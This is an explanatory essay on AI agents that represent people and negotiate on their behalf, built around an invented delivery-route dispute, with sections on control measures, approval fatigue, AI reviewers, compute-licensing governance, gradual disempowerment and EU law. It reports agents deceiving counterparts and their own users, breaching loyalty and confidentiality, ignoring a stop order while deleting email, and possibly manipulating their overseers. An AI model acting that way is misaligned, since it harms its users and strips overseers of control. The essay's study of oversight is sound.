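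Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The AI's statements were clearer and presented the majority's position better, but did not differ significantly in how they included the minority's. Groups disagreed less after AI mediation, but not after discussion without a mediator.

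The criticism round seems to matter most for people like the fifty residents who face the road. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than that. The revised statements also received more approval. A process that doesn't go back to the participants for criticism would lose both effects.

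*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system's participants never interact with one another directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the theory behind the machine's name, since Habermas didn't hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. It finds that such criticisms share the view that people's endorsement of a statement isn't enough, and that they must also be able to trace, contest and reshape what the system makes of their contributions.

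The participants had at least read the statement and could say what was wrong with it. Checking a statement this way takes time, which is why people want representatives.

### Agents that take part while their users are away

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website that removes most of that burden by having people's agents debate on their behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At regular intervals, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. Users may not know about most of the debates, but they can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them.

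Agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote them on their own than when the user had been interviewed on the topic. Average text similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar, and a longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Most likely, the model fills in its own view where it has too little information about the user's. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic and users weren't randomly assigned to interviews.

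Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 ever revised one. Most users probably didn't look, since it is hard to believe that the agents were right nearly every time when 36 people all supposedly chose the same opening. A correction changes the agent's memory and so its future contributions, but similar mistakes in earlier debates remain until the user finds each one, and there are more to find the more the agent has done.

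Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, with AI models judging how well each statement represented the agents' users. The site's own method did best with both judges. But the judges disagreed about a statement written to be as specific as possible. One preferred it to a standard summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, the other in 87%. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for asking the people themselves. The experiment also showed a trade-off, because the statements that agents recognised as theirs were mostly too vague to act on. On the street, 300 agents could all endorse "nights should be reasonably quiet" without anyone deciding when the trucks must stop.

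### When one side has the better agent

A vague statement wastes everyone's time, but a weak agent negotiating over money loses money for the person it represents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale price and the buyer had a budget. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, played both sides.

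| Pairing | Effect on the price |
|---|---|
| Weak buyer, strong seller | Buyer pays about 1% to 2% more |
| Strong buyer, weak seller | Seller gets 7% to 14% less |

The weak sellers got prices that were 9.5% lower on average. Their costs didn't fall, so they lost a larger percentage of their profit.

Some agents failed at more basic tasks. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Several models revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed price. Agents also bargained less hard when the budget was large. Most of these models are now obsolete, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the agents' instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. But there is still a gap between strong and weak agents, as Anthropic's market showed.

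*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether AI agents behave as the law expects a human agent to behave. The benchmark covers five duties: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. In 1,435 test scenarios, such as refunds and rent deposits, 17 openly available models negotiated against a scripted opponent. Depending on the model, 6% to 75% of cases ended in the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, so reaching an agreement does not show that an agent faithfully represented the person it spoke for.

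Liu also measured how much an agent loses by revealing the least its principal would accept. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain, but it captured nothing when it added a sentence stating that minimum. Deployed agents may do better, because the scripted opponent exploits every such disclosure, which real opponents often fail to do, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Still, the residents' agent could lose their gain in the same way. If it says they would accept 1,000 euros a month for the depot, the firms can offer exactly that, and the residents lose the gain of about 1,667 that an equal split would have given them. The agent has to make clear that the night route is far worse than the depot, but it can do so without naming a minimum payment.

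A person who stays in touch with the agent might prevent such losses. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, even though the agents without one had received the same preferences in writing. A conversation at the start produced about half the gain, and a user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

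The improvement came mostly from harder bargaining. It was largest in games about a price or the division of a sum, and absent in two games where both parties could gain by finding a good trade. Only one side had a user, so at least in the games about dividing a sum, its gain was the other side's loss. With a user present, the agents also misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they did something similar to their own user, for example by inventing a deadline. This behavior was not associated with better payouts.

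Users can also get in the way of good agreements. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested groups of people who could trade on their own or use an AI model that was better at the game than humans are. More people preferred the model as an adviser (44%) than as a delegate that acted for them (19%). Yet the group's total gain rose significantly only when delegates were available, because people changed or ignored the adviser's proposals and reverted to the trades they would have made anyway. Overriding the model is a mistake in a game with known payoffs, but in a real neighbourhood, a resident who overrides her agent may have information it lacks. The total gain also leaves out anyone who doesn't take part.

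Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. That might work when people can choose whom they deal with, as when selling a bicycle. The residents can't choose a delivery firm with a weaker agent, because the trucks come whichever agent planned the route. A publicly funded agent would suit them better, provided it runs on a model as strong as the firms' and the firms don't supply it.

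### Does having a representative amount to inclusion?

An accurate AI agent can bring an absent resident's interests into a decision, but correctly guessing her view doesn't make her a co-author of that decision. She comes closer if she chose to have an agent, told it what mattered to her, and can see and change what it says.

Consent is therefore the first thing to check. The firms could build 300 agents from census data, let them debate for an afternoon and announce that the whole street had taken part, without any resident knowing. Even a person who signed up may have agreed only to one discussion about trucks, not to every discussion her agent later joins, so permission should be limited to a stated subject and period.

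Fidelity is hard to judge because an agent can be right about someone's tastes but wrong about their situation. In Anthropic's market, one employee's agent correctly inferred what he liked, but bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The street's organisers could test for such errors by holding back five questions from each interview, putting them to both the resident and her agent, and counting how often the answers match. They should also check how well a neighbour's agent predicts her answers. If it does equally well, her own agent adds little beyond what any resident might say.

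People who take part in a discussion can also change their minds. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them, so people changed their minds even when they were absent. But the researchers' instructions let an agent adjust the position it argues for when the discussion undermines the person's reasons, so it may concede to an argument the person has never heard and might have answered. The agent should ask the person whether she agrees with the concession. Low and colleagues suggest that people who correct an agent should be able to say whether it misrepresented them or they have changed their minds, because only the first is evidence against the agent.

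An agent can also drift from the views of the person it represents without hearing a good argument. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the underlying model's own leanings as a debate went on. Groups of agents can also develop biases that none of them shows alone. If all 300 agents on the street run on one model that tends to compromise, the fifty residents facing the road may find that their agents have traded away three nights a week. The signs are that agents express their opinions in the same phrases, agree unanimously and quickly, and reach nearly the same results when the organisers swap two residents' interviews.

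The remaining objection is that agents are less accountable than human representatives. Voters can remove a human representative who lets them down, and that person has a reputation to lose. Neither is true of an agent, so an organisation has to answer for it, and the residents need a way to change providers. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Noveck sets out standards for governments that use AI to digest public comments, and these also suit agent representatives. The results should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and be traceable to the original evidence. The people concerned should be able to contest the results, which should be clearly linked to an actual decision. Habermolt lets users contest what their agents write, but so few do that the right has little practical effect.

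Supporters of representatives make the strong counterargument that many people would otherwise have no say. Most residents will never attend a planning meeting, and those who do are rarely the night workers or the people who can't read the leaflet. An agent can interview these people in their own language at four in the afternoon. Ten-minute interviews with all 300 residents would take 50 hours of their time in total, while one two-hour meeting for everyone would take 600. Pattison and colleagues add that agents, whatever inequalities they create, could do much to reduce the power that online platforms hold over their users. Participants in the human study also preferred a representative to the single AI.

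This reply is convincing when people would otherwise go unheard. It doesn't justify replacing a meeting they would have attended, which a firm has a strong incentive to do because agents cost less and spare it from facing angry residents. A claim that 300 residents were consulted means little if nobody checked what the agents said for 280 of them. One safeguard is to publish separate counts of residents who spoke for themselves, those who checked what an agent said for them, and those whose agents nobody checked.

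Some people can't give an interview, such as a two-year-old or next year's tenant, and others will refuse or never answer the door. An agent can still point out the harm they would probably suffer, as long as everyone treats this as an estimate, but it should have no power to agree to anything for them. A mistaken objection would take up some of the other parties' time and might block a good plan, but mistaken consent could let the firms claim that people had accepted the trucks under their windows.

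## Keeping the power to approve, stop and reverse agents' decisions

Even if every resident of the invented street is represented, the firms' agents will sometimes make an agreement that harms residents. People therefore need ways to control the agents while the agents are working, and it matters who holds these powers. Firm A's manager could carefully review every truck booking and still approve the night route because it is good for Firm A.

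### Seven means of control

The right form of control for a decision depends on how quickly the agents make it, how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo it.

| Means of control | Decisions it suits | Who can hold it | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the agent acts | Few and slow, with high stakes or effects that are hard to undo | Usually the principal; outsiders if a rule requires their consent | People approve out of habit |
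| Limits on what agents may agree | Fast and frequent, with harms that people can foresee | Whoever sets the rules for all the agents, ideally with outsiders | Exceptions pile up and circumstances change |
| Checking a random sample | Fast and frequent, with small stakes each time | The principal or an independent inspector | The firm influences the sample, or nobody acts on the findings |
| Escalation to a panel | Unusual or disputed cases that can wait some days | Principals and outsiders together | A backlog turns into automatic approval |
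| A right to halt the agents | Continuing harm that people can safely interrupt | Outsiders | Stopping becomes too expensive |
| Delayed effect | Lasting arrangements that aren't urgent | Outsiders, who can object before anything happens | Notices go unread, or firms call everything urgent |
| Reversal with compensation | Harm that money can repair | A panel, the city or a court, at outsiders' request | Records disappear, or claims cost more than they bring in |

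Most of what agents do would take people too long to approve. Reviewing 400 agreements a day for one minute each takes almost seven hours. Reviewing a random 20 of them for fifteen minutes each takes five hours and allows a much closer look. But if one of the 400 is harmful, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it. If a similar agreement recurs every day, the chance of sampling at least one within 30 days is 79%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated harmful agreements, but it will usually miss a single one.

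Limits work however fast an agent acts, provided that something other than the agent enforces them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A night ban built into the firms' booking system avoids this problem.

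Designers can combine limits with approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate where rules always block some actions, always allow others, and leave the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. This sorting can easily go wrong for outsiders. Firm A can cancel a truck booking with one message, so its software might class the night route as easy to undo, even though the residents can't get back the sleep they've already lost. Whoever writes the categories should judge reversibility from the position of the people harmed.

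A panel needs the power to refuse a whole kind of agreement as well as a particular one. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what agents may do. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. If the street's panel can refuse only a truck at 2:00, the agents may propose one at 2:15. The panel also needs a rule for cases it doesn't reach in time, because if silence counts as approval, the firms benefit when the panel falls behind.

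Delaying an agreement costs money even when the agreement is good. Holding back the shared depot for two weeks would cost the firms and residents about 2,300 euros in total, while two weeks of the night route would cost the residents 7,000 euros. A two-week delay seems reasonable for an arrangement that will last a year, but it would make no sense for a parcel that has to change vans in the next ten minutes.

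The right to halt the depot also needs conditions, or a rival courier could recruit one resident to stop it at will. The rules might require ten households to request a halt, which would end after a week unless the panel extended it. The halt should act directly on the booking system rather than be a request to the agents.

Reversing decisions and compensating the people harmed can deter harm as well as repair it, but only if it happens often enough. If the firms always had to pay the residents' 15,000 euros a month, the night route would lose them 3,000 euros a month and they wouldn't start it. If only half of such cases are discovered, they pay 7,500 a month on average and keep 4,500. Compensation deters the firms only if they have to pay it more than 80% of the time, or if the payment exceeds the harm.

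### Approval without review

Most of the evidence on approval comes from people who use AI agents to write software. These agents ask for permission before they run a command or open certain files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully read the code their agents wrote. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

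Developers who knew of the risks didn't seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The link with awareness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than their peers for six of the seven types. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers.

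Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

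Anthropic published these results to justify letting an AI system review most requests instead. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so real users may do better. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Settling decisions in advance might help if attention runs out, and Yan tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things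 and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40%.

The reason seems to be that they rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules stopped 31 such actions without further effort. People in every group reported a high degree of control, so their reports didn't show how much control they had. Only 35 people set rules, and Yan didn't assign all of them at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it suggests that residents would do better to ask for "no night trucks" than for "ask us about night trucks".

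Requests also often contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that choosing "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens the agent's permissions. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference, so the firms shouldn't treat forty approvals from a panel as permission to stop asking.

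People are more likely to reject an agent's proposals when they have something concrete to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its individual requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared files before and after an agent's changes were less likely to allow four sensitive types of action. A city officer could probably do more with a monthly map of the trucks on each street than with 400 bookings a day.

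Approval habits change with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving steps to watching the work. Watching is possible for a developer at a screen, but not for a resident when two firms' agents negotiate overnight.

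### Handing review to another AI system

In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly let through. On these figures, human approval would be hard to defend as the better safeguard for such commands. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, accept that agents act faster than people can oversee them. But they warn that putting more algorithms in charge of algorithms steadily leaves people less room to act, and they want people to keep leading the audits.

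The more immediate problem for outsiders is that the reviewer in Anthropic's system checks whether actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment fit what the user intended. The night route fits Firm A's intentions, so a reviewer would catch it only if someone had given it the residents' limits. Even then, somebody would have to check a sample of the reviewer's decisions.

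### What OpenClaw users report about supervision

Supervising an agent takes work, even for people who chose to have one. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They collected Reddit posts from the end of January to late April 2026, then used an AI model to select first-person accounts and label each one with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met and what the user said happened as a result. The main analysis covered 73,093 posts and 21 values, including autonomy, dependability, affordability and privacy.

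Overall, the value at stake was met in 54.6% of posts. Where users described a result of using the agent, the rate varied widely with the kind of result:

| Result described in the post | Number of posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
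| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Ma and colleagues sorted the values into six groups, and in every group the value was unmet in most posts about supervision work. It was met in 46.9% of these posts when they concerned the agent's autonomy and in 10.3% when they concerned who can use the agent. These figures don't show that supervision fails 70% of the time, because people who write about the effort of supervising are presumably often complaining, one person can write many posts, and the AI model made some labelling errors. The consistency across groups is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

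The study also separates three things that people often group together as human oversight. A gate is a limit the user sets once that holds without anyone watching. A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request needs an answer while the agent is working. Users were generally content with gates and records. One had a standing rule that nothing went out without a human, and otherwise left the agent alone. Requests caused most of the trouble. One user's computer kept showing permission prompts for things the user had already told the agent to do, and another's approval windows never appeared on the machine.

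Users wrote all of these posts, so they aren't evidence of what outsiders experience. But outsiders are less able to answer requests, since they didn't install the agent, may not know it exists and, on the invented street, are asleep at the time that matters most. A ban on night bookings and a public count of trucks would require much less effort from them than answering a message at two in the morning.

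### The Resourced Authority model

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for affected people to decide together whether an agent may run at all. An agent can't act without computing power, so they let people's support determine how much of it the agent gets. Their model divides time into periods, and each period goes as follows:

1. An outside authority certifies how much computing the agent may safely use. No amount of support can raise this ceiling. The firm that runs the agent deposits a bond.
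2. People whose identity someone has verified contribute either for the agent or against it. They use a separate currency, which the agent can't hold.
3. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions: *S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².
4. The agent may run if it is within its certified limits, its supporters reach a minimum, and their support exceeds the objectors' by a set margin. The margin for starting can be larger than the margin for continuing, so that small changes don't switch the agent on and off.
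5. The larger the net support, the more computing the agent gets, up to the ceiling. The budget takes the form of a signed licence that the computer chip checks itself. When the licence expires or runs out, the agent stops.
6. Afterwards, the hardware can show which model ran and how much computing it used. Whether it did harm requires a separate judgement, which people can challenge. If a finding of harm stands, the bond goes to the objectors who suffered it, and the next period begins.

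In the paper's example, five people contribute 4 each in favour. The square roots of their contributions add up to 10, which is squared to give a support of 100. One objector contributes 36, for a support of 36. Although the objector contributes more than the five supporters together (36 against 20), the agent has a net support of 64 and may run if the margin is no higher than 64. When everyone on a side contributes the same amount, that side's support is its total contribution times the number of contributors, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total.

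Suppose the residents of the invented street use this method to decide on the night route, and each contributes exactly as much as they have at stake. The 250 people round the corner contribute 4 euros each, which gives (250 × 2)² = 250,000 in favour. The fifty with bedrooms facing the street contribute 320 euros each, which gives 50² × 320 = 800,000 against. Net support is −550,000, so the route is refused. The margin of 3.2 to 1 against falls between the results of equal votes (250 to 50 in favour) and votes by stake (16 to 1 against).

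The result is quite sensitive to the assumed contributions. If the fifty can afford only 80 euros each, their support falls to 200,000 and the 250 have more support. The firms could also spend 2,250 euros to give each of the 250 residents 9 euros to add to their contributions. That would raise support for the route to 812,500, enough to win if the margin is small. Chandra and colleagues leave protection against collusion and fake identities to other systems. Even without cheating, 448 people who gain 4 euros each would have more support than the fifty, although they would gain 1,792 euros in total and the fifty would lose 16,000.

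The paper supports its model with proofs but no experiment, and its main theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else's stakes. The model covers a single agent, and the paper leaves cases with two, like the street's, for later work. The model also excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, which the safety ceiling has to prevent. It suits agents whose effects grow with the computing they use, so it may not suit route planning, where an agent with one minute of computing could agree to a year of night trucks.

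The bond does not fully protect outsiders. Only people who contributed against the agent can receive money from it, so a resident who never heard about the decision gets nothing for her lost sleep. To attract firms, the scheme also caps their liability at the amount of the bond as long as they stay within the authorised limits. If the bond is 20,000 euros and three months of trucks cost the residents 45,000, the residents bear the remaining 25,000.

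Chandra and colleagues consider the central open problem to be that the agent can manipulate the people who decide whether it runs. It might persuade them, fake popular support or behave unusually well before a decision, and then receive computing from the vote it influenced. For example, the firms' agents might keep the street quiet during the weeks when people contribute. Chandra and colleagues suggest basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion, and having a halt pause the agent for a fair review instead of shutting it down instantly. They accept that these measures limit the problem without solving it.

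### Can anyone guarantee inclusion?

A technical guarantee that agents can't carry out an agreement unless the people it affects are able to stop it is only as reliable as the institution behind it. For example, a chip can be designed to shut down without a valid licence, but whoever holds the key for signing licences ultimately decides whether the chip keeps running, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected before anyone can contribute.

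That institution may keep its power and still be unable to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can retain the legal authority and technical means to stop a system while depending on it so much that stopping it would cause serious disruption. Suppose that after two years of the depot agreement, the firms have dismissed their human planners and the local pharmacy no longer keeps a week's stock, because the agents deliver every morning. The residents still have the right to halt the agents, but using it would now leave patients without medicine.

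Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and states broadly produce what people want.
2. They do so partly because they rely on people. This gives people some influence, and systems that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse.
3. As AI systems take over more of the work, these systems will need people less, and this source of influence will weaken.
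4. The systems depend on one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, without any sudden takeover by AI.

Outsiders already face a small version of the third step. The delivery firms have never needed the residents, so they could ignore them. The residents' main protection is the city, which needs them as voters, taxpayers and workers. If agents came to do most of the city's work and firms like these paid most of its taxes, the city would have less reason to side with fifty residents who can't sleep. A formal right to halt the agents would then depend on officials who lose little by ignoring it.

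*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. People might notice what is happening and interrupt it. But each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. Firm A saves money by dismissing its planners whether or not Firm B does the same, and neither firm bears the loss of the residents' power to stop them.

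Another reply is that people keep rights without being useful. Retired people still receive pensions, and children have a right to medical care even though they do no work. This shows that influence doesn't depend on each person's usefulness. It is weaker evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone's work, since pensioners have votes, children have parents, and both live among people whose work others still depend on. Kulveit and colleagues could say that we have never seen such rights survive without that support, but history doesn't settle the matter, because we have never seen them fail in that situation either.

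Keeping people involved in the work may not be enough to keep it in line with human values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI systems whose output reflects different values from those of people working alone. If such teams are more efficient, they could outcompete people who work without AI, and important work would drift away from human values even with people taking part. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than what happens in individual conversations with AI, so evidence from those conversations doesn't establish that it is happening. The data on approval doesn't establish it either, because people who click "allow" too quickly have stopped paying attention but still have their authority and can change how they work.

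The claim that designers can guarantee inclusion therefore seems too strong. Any guarantee needs someone with the power and motive to enforce it, and no design can ensure that there will always be such a person. Ordinary rights have the same limitation but are still worth having. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't consider dependence inevitable. It recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and tested procedures for switching over. It focuses on whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, rather than whether they have a nominal right to.

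The invented street could test this. Twice a year, the firms would switch off both agents for a day without warning their staff, and people would plan the routes instead. The city would publish how many parcels came late, whether the pharmacy got its medicine and how much the day cost. If the cost rises from one test to the next, the right to halt the agents is becoming harder to use, and the city can require the firms to rehire a planner or the pharmacy to hold more stock while doing so is still cheap.

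## Legal rights to be informed, consulted and heard

The hypothetical residents can halt the agents only if the firms have agreed to it or the city has required it. Legislation already gives some affected people rights of their own, which fall into four kinds. A right to be told entitles people to learn about a decision or the system that makes it. A right to be consulted obliges the decision-maker to ask for their views, which it may then ignore. A right to contest lets them demand that a human reconsider the decision. A right to block means the plan cannot go ahead without their consent or a ruling that replaces it.

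Legislation often grants one of these rights without the others. The main European examples come from the EU AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's law on personal data, and German labour law:

| Provision | Right | Who holds it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | To be told | Workers and their representatives, and people about whom certain systems help make decisions | 2 December 2027 |
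| AI Act, Article 27 | None (the deployer lists affected groups) | Nobody | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | To be told the reasons | A person subject to a decision | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | To be consulted "where appropriate" | People whose data an organisation plans to use | 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | To contest | A person subject to a fully automated decision | 2018 |
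| German Works Constitution Act, Section 87 | To block | Works councils | Already in force |

### What the AI Act gives affected people

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products (Annex I) or if its maker intends it for use in one of eight areas, such as education, employment or the courts (Annex III).

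The agents that plan the invented night route probably fall outside both. Annex III covers road traffic systems only if they are safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act so that systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency don't count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Annex III does cover systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour, such as an agent that assigns shifts according to each driver's punctuality. The Act could therefore give rights to drivers but not to residents, even if the same software plans the route and assigns the shifts.

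Even for high-risk systems, the rights are modest. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The overseers work for the organisation that uses the system. Their task is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they should consider more than their employer's profit. But an outsider can't order them to stop the system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may explain itself so confidently that the reviewer trusts it too much.

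Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Users of Annex III systems must also inform people that the systems are being used to make, or help make, decisions about them. Neither duty includes asking the people informed for their views.

Article 27 comes closest to the question of who is affected. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe:

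- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific harms these people may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harms occur

Organisations then notify a supervisory authority. The law requires them to list the affected groups, but they can complete all six parts without speaking to anyone in those groups.

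The Act mentions involving these groups only in its preamble, which explains the Act but creates no duties. According to *Recital 96* (AI Act Service Desk, European Commission), deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments.

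The Omnibus does not require it. It asks the EU's AI Office for a questionnaire template, which may include an automated tool, and lets organisations copy relevant parts of their data protection assessments. Copying saves work, but a data protection assessment mainly concerns people whose data the organisation uses, so a list of affected people copied from it may leave out everyone the system affects in other ways.

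Under Article 86, someone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, which matters because people so often approve what an agent proposes. But an explanation doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision.

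### When the AI Act's rights begin

Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and postponed the rules for high-risk products under Annex I to 2 August 2028. They said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore already exists formally. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can successfully use the right before then.

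If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that replaces the model behind its agent may well be making such a change, but it has an incentive to argue otherwise.

### Consultation and contest under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, an organisation must assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(9) also requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", without endangering commercial interests or security.

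This is a duty to consult, unlike the suggestion in Recital 96, but the organisation is the first to judge when consultation is appropriate. Consultation is still only the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder. If a firm's assessments always conclude that consultation would be inappropriate, the duty has no practical effect.

Article 22 gives people more power over individual decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

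There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when she has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The residents would gain little from any of this, because the GDPR protects people from certain uses of their data, and a decision can do them great harm without using their data. The night route seriously affects the residents' sleep, but the agents presumably choose it from maps, truck positions and delivery addresses, without evaluating anything about the residents.

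### A right to block in German workplaces

German workers have a stronger position. Under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the employees, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts usually apply this rule to any technology that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council can delay a system until the two sides agree or the board rules, but it has no permanent veto.

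If Firm A is in Germany and its agent records when each driver reaches each stop, the works council can block the agent. The same section gives the council a say over when the working day begins and ends, so night shifts also need its agreement. Firm A's drivers could therefore stop the night route through the council, but the residents have no such power, even though they lose more from the route.

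The drivers may not want to. The council represents employees, and if they want the extra pay for night work, it may agree to the trucks in return for better shifts. Its power also does not extend to Firm B's drivers or self-employed couriers. Still, the example shows that legislators can give a group a role in approving technology without stopping business. The AI Act leaves such rights in place, since it allows member states to keep rules more favourable to workers.

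### Two rules from outside Europe

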